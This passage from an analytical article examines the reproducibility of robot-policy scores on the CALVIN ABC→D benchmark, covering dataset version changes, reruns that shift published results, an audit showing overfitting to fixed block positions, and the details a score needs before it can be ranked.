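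The first two changes affect the test itself. The CALVIN preprint appeared in December 2021 and a journal accepted the paper in May 2022, so the baseline's published scores, the starting point for measuring progress, could come from before or after these changes. This uncertainty matters little next to the rise from 0.32 to 4.75, but it could matter when comparing the baseline with another policy from 2022.

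The arm setting, called `use_nullspace`, presumably affects where the simulator puts the robot's elbow. The arm has seven joints, but the position and orientation of its gripper take only six numbers, so the elbow can be in different positions while the gripper stays in the same place. Mees and colleagues tell anyone with an older download to change the setting in the configuration files for both training and validation. With an old file, the elbow could take a different path and perhaps hit something, even if the policy's commands were the same.

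The September 2022 corrections matter most for ABC→D because they concern its training data. The scene file `scene_info.npy` seems to record which frames come from which environment, though this is unconfirmed. If so, an error in it would mainly affect researchers who select data by environment, for example to train only on A and B.

All the policies in the table of scores from 2023 onwards appeared after the last of these changes, so the changes can't explain the rise from 2.48 to 4.78 if everyone used current files. But a laboratory may still be training on a copy of the dataset that it downloaded before September 2022, and papers can repeat an old score long after the test has changed.

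The changelog may not cover every difference between versions. It lists new criteria for pushing and lifting, but the settings of the FLOWER run that mbreuss published also have higher thresholds for the drawer and the sliding door than those in the original paper. The code may have differed from the paper from the start, or someone may have changed the thresholds later. The exact commit (the saved version of the code) is therefore more informative than the year of a test.

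Textures rendered on a graphics card differ slightly from those rendered on the main processor, which can affect scores from any year. Mees and colleagues mention this particularly for tests of pretrained models. A policy trained on one set of textures may do slightly worse with the other, but how much this changes the average length is unconfirmed.

### The same policy with different scores

Jiang and colleagues reran GR-1 and RoboFlamingo on the official 1,000 chains, and then on 2,000 new chains from the same generator.

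| Policy | Published score | Rerun, official chains | Rerun, new chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR-1 | 3.06 | 3.244 | 3.137 |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.48 | 2.367 | 2.298 |

GR-1 scored 0.18 higher in the rerun than in the published result, and RoboFlamingo 0.11 lower. GR-1's lead over RoboFlamingo therefore grew from 0.58 to 0.88 without any change to either method. Possible reasons include a different checkpoint, other software versions and small numerical differences between computers.

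Numerical differences can matter because each action affects what the policy sees next. If two graphics cards round a number differently, the gripper's position may differ by a fraction of a millimetre, and a block it barely held in one run may slip in the other. Jiang and colleagues therefore distinguish several levels of reproducibility. In the strictest, every state, image and action is identical. In a weaker one, the average matches even if the policy fails in different chains. For independent reruns, they ask only that researchers follow the documented protocol and get results that agree within statistical uncertainty.

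These reruns give a rough idea of which gaps in the table matter. RoboVLMs, Seer-Large and VPP are within 0.04 of each other, much less than the differences between GR-1's scores, so their order means little. The same is true of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and MMaDA-VLA, which are 0.03 apart. The gap of 1.69 between GR-1 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is far too large for such variation to explain.

Some reruns also change the model. Xia and colleagues list OpenVLA at 3.27 and note that this is a reproduction in which the model predicts several actions at once. The same 91.3% success rate on the first instruction already appears in *FLOWER* from 2025, so the result probably comes from an earlier paper. It is a fair comparison for other policies that also do this, but it isn't a score for OpenVLA as originally released.

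### What the 2026 audit shows about CALVIN

Jiang and colleagues looked for four problems in five robot benchmarks, but they did not find all four in CALVIN.

The first problem is that a policy may score well without the ability people think the score measures. One probe combines a pretrained image encoder with a small network that outputs actions. It has no language encoder and no pretraining on robot data. It looks up one of 34 learned codes, one for each subtask, instead of reading the instruction, so all sentences for the same subtask lead to the same code. The probe scored 3.242 on ABC→D, higher than the published scores of GR-1 and RoboFlamingo.

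A score of about 3.2 is therefore no evidence that a policy understands language beyond telling the 34 subtasks apart, and it doesn't show that the policy needed a large model or robot pretraining. The probe's result is less informative about higher scores. Jiang and colleagues write at one point that the probe matches the state of the art on CALVIN, but in their table it is 1.54 subtasks behind. A larger model with the same 34 codes might close some of that gap, and testing one would show how much language understanding the newest scores require.

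The second problem is overfitting to the test, which shows in the lower scores when the blocks start in varied positions.

| Policy | Fixed positions | Varied positions | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.165 | 3.138 | 25% |
| GR-1 | 3.244 | 2.495 | 23% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.367 | 1.869 | 21% |

The order of the policies stays the same, so the fixed positions don't fully explain the progress from RoboFlamingo to X-VLA. But X-VLA's lead shrinks by about 29%, from 1.80 to 1.27 subtasks. The standard test therefore seems to overstate the improvement.

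There is only weak evidence that researchers have gradually adapted their methods to the test. Jiang and colleagues note that later policies show greater drops, which could reflect such a trend, but the three policies lose similar shares of their original scores. Under the constant-p model, the failure rate per subtask rises by about 7 percentage points for RoboFlamingo, 8 for GR-1 and 9 for X-VLA. Most of X-VLA's larger drop in average length comes from its higher original score, and three policies are too few to establish a trend.

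The other two problems apply less directly to CALVIN. For the other four benchmarks, but not for CALVIN, Jiang and colleagues calculated how many claimed improvements are provably significant, so their figure of 19.8% for LIBERO doesn't cover CALVIN papers. Their general argument still applies, because an average alone doesn't show whether two policies failed in the same chains. The last problem arises when researchers can collect training data very close to the test and so avoid the generalization it is meant to measure. Jiang and colleagues demonstrate this on SimplerEnv, a simulated test for policies usually trained on real robot recordings. They think the problem doesn't apply to CALVIN because the gap between its training data and its test is small. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, however, presents ABC→D as a measure of out-of-distribution generalization, meaning performance in conditions unlike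 those in training.

### What a score needs before it can be ranked

Chen and colleagues give a good example of explicit reporting, although their result is for D→D. They list the 1,000 chains by number, from 0 to 999, and state the limit of 360 steps per subtask. Their policies predict ten actions at a time and replan after five. They also give the starting model, number of training steps and random seed, and confirm that neither policy had missing or duplicate chains.

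A chain-by-chain comparison of two policies, one with a new module and one without it, found a gain of 0.145 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.075 to 0.217. On the first instruction, 182 chains succeeded only with the module and 143 only without it, so the results differed in 325 chains for a net gain of 39. Each policy comes from a single training run, so the interval doesn't cover differences between runs.

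An ABC→D score needs the same details, plus a few that matter when the policies come from different laboratories.

| Detail to report | Why it matters for a ranking |
|---|---|
| Training desks, and where any reinforcement learning took place | Practice in D means that D is no longer an unseen desk |
| Starting model, outside data and amount of training | The same starting model can produce very different scores |
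| Cameras, depth and robot state | They determine which policies are comparable |
| Use of unlabelled play, and the source of the training sentences | Policies trained on the same split may have learned from different examples |
| Actions predicted at once, actions carried out before replanning, and step limit | They affect how quickly and how often a policy can correct itself |
| Code commit, dataset version, configuration files and renderer | They determine the scenes, the images and the criteria for success |
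| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | Choosing the best one in D raises the score |
| Number of training runs | One run may be unusually good or bad |
| Number of chains and the result for each | They allow others to calculate the uncertainty and compare policies chain by chain |

Researchers who claim a small improvement should also rerun the older policy with the same code and on the same chains. This requires both the trained model and the script that produced its score, and Jiang and colleagues found that most developers don't release both. Without a rerun, a lead of 0.1 over a published score is too small to show which policy is better.
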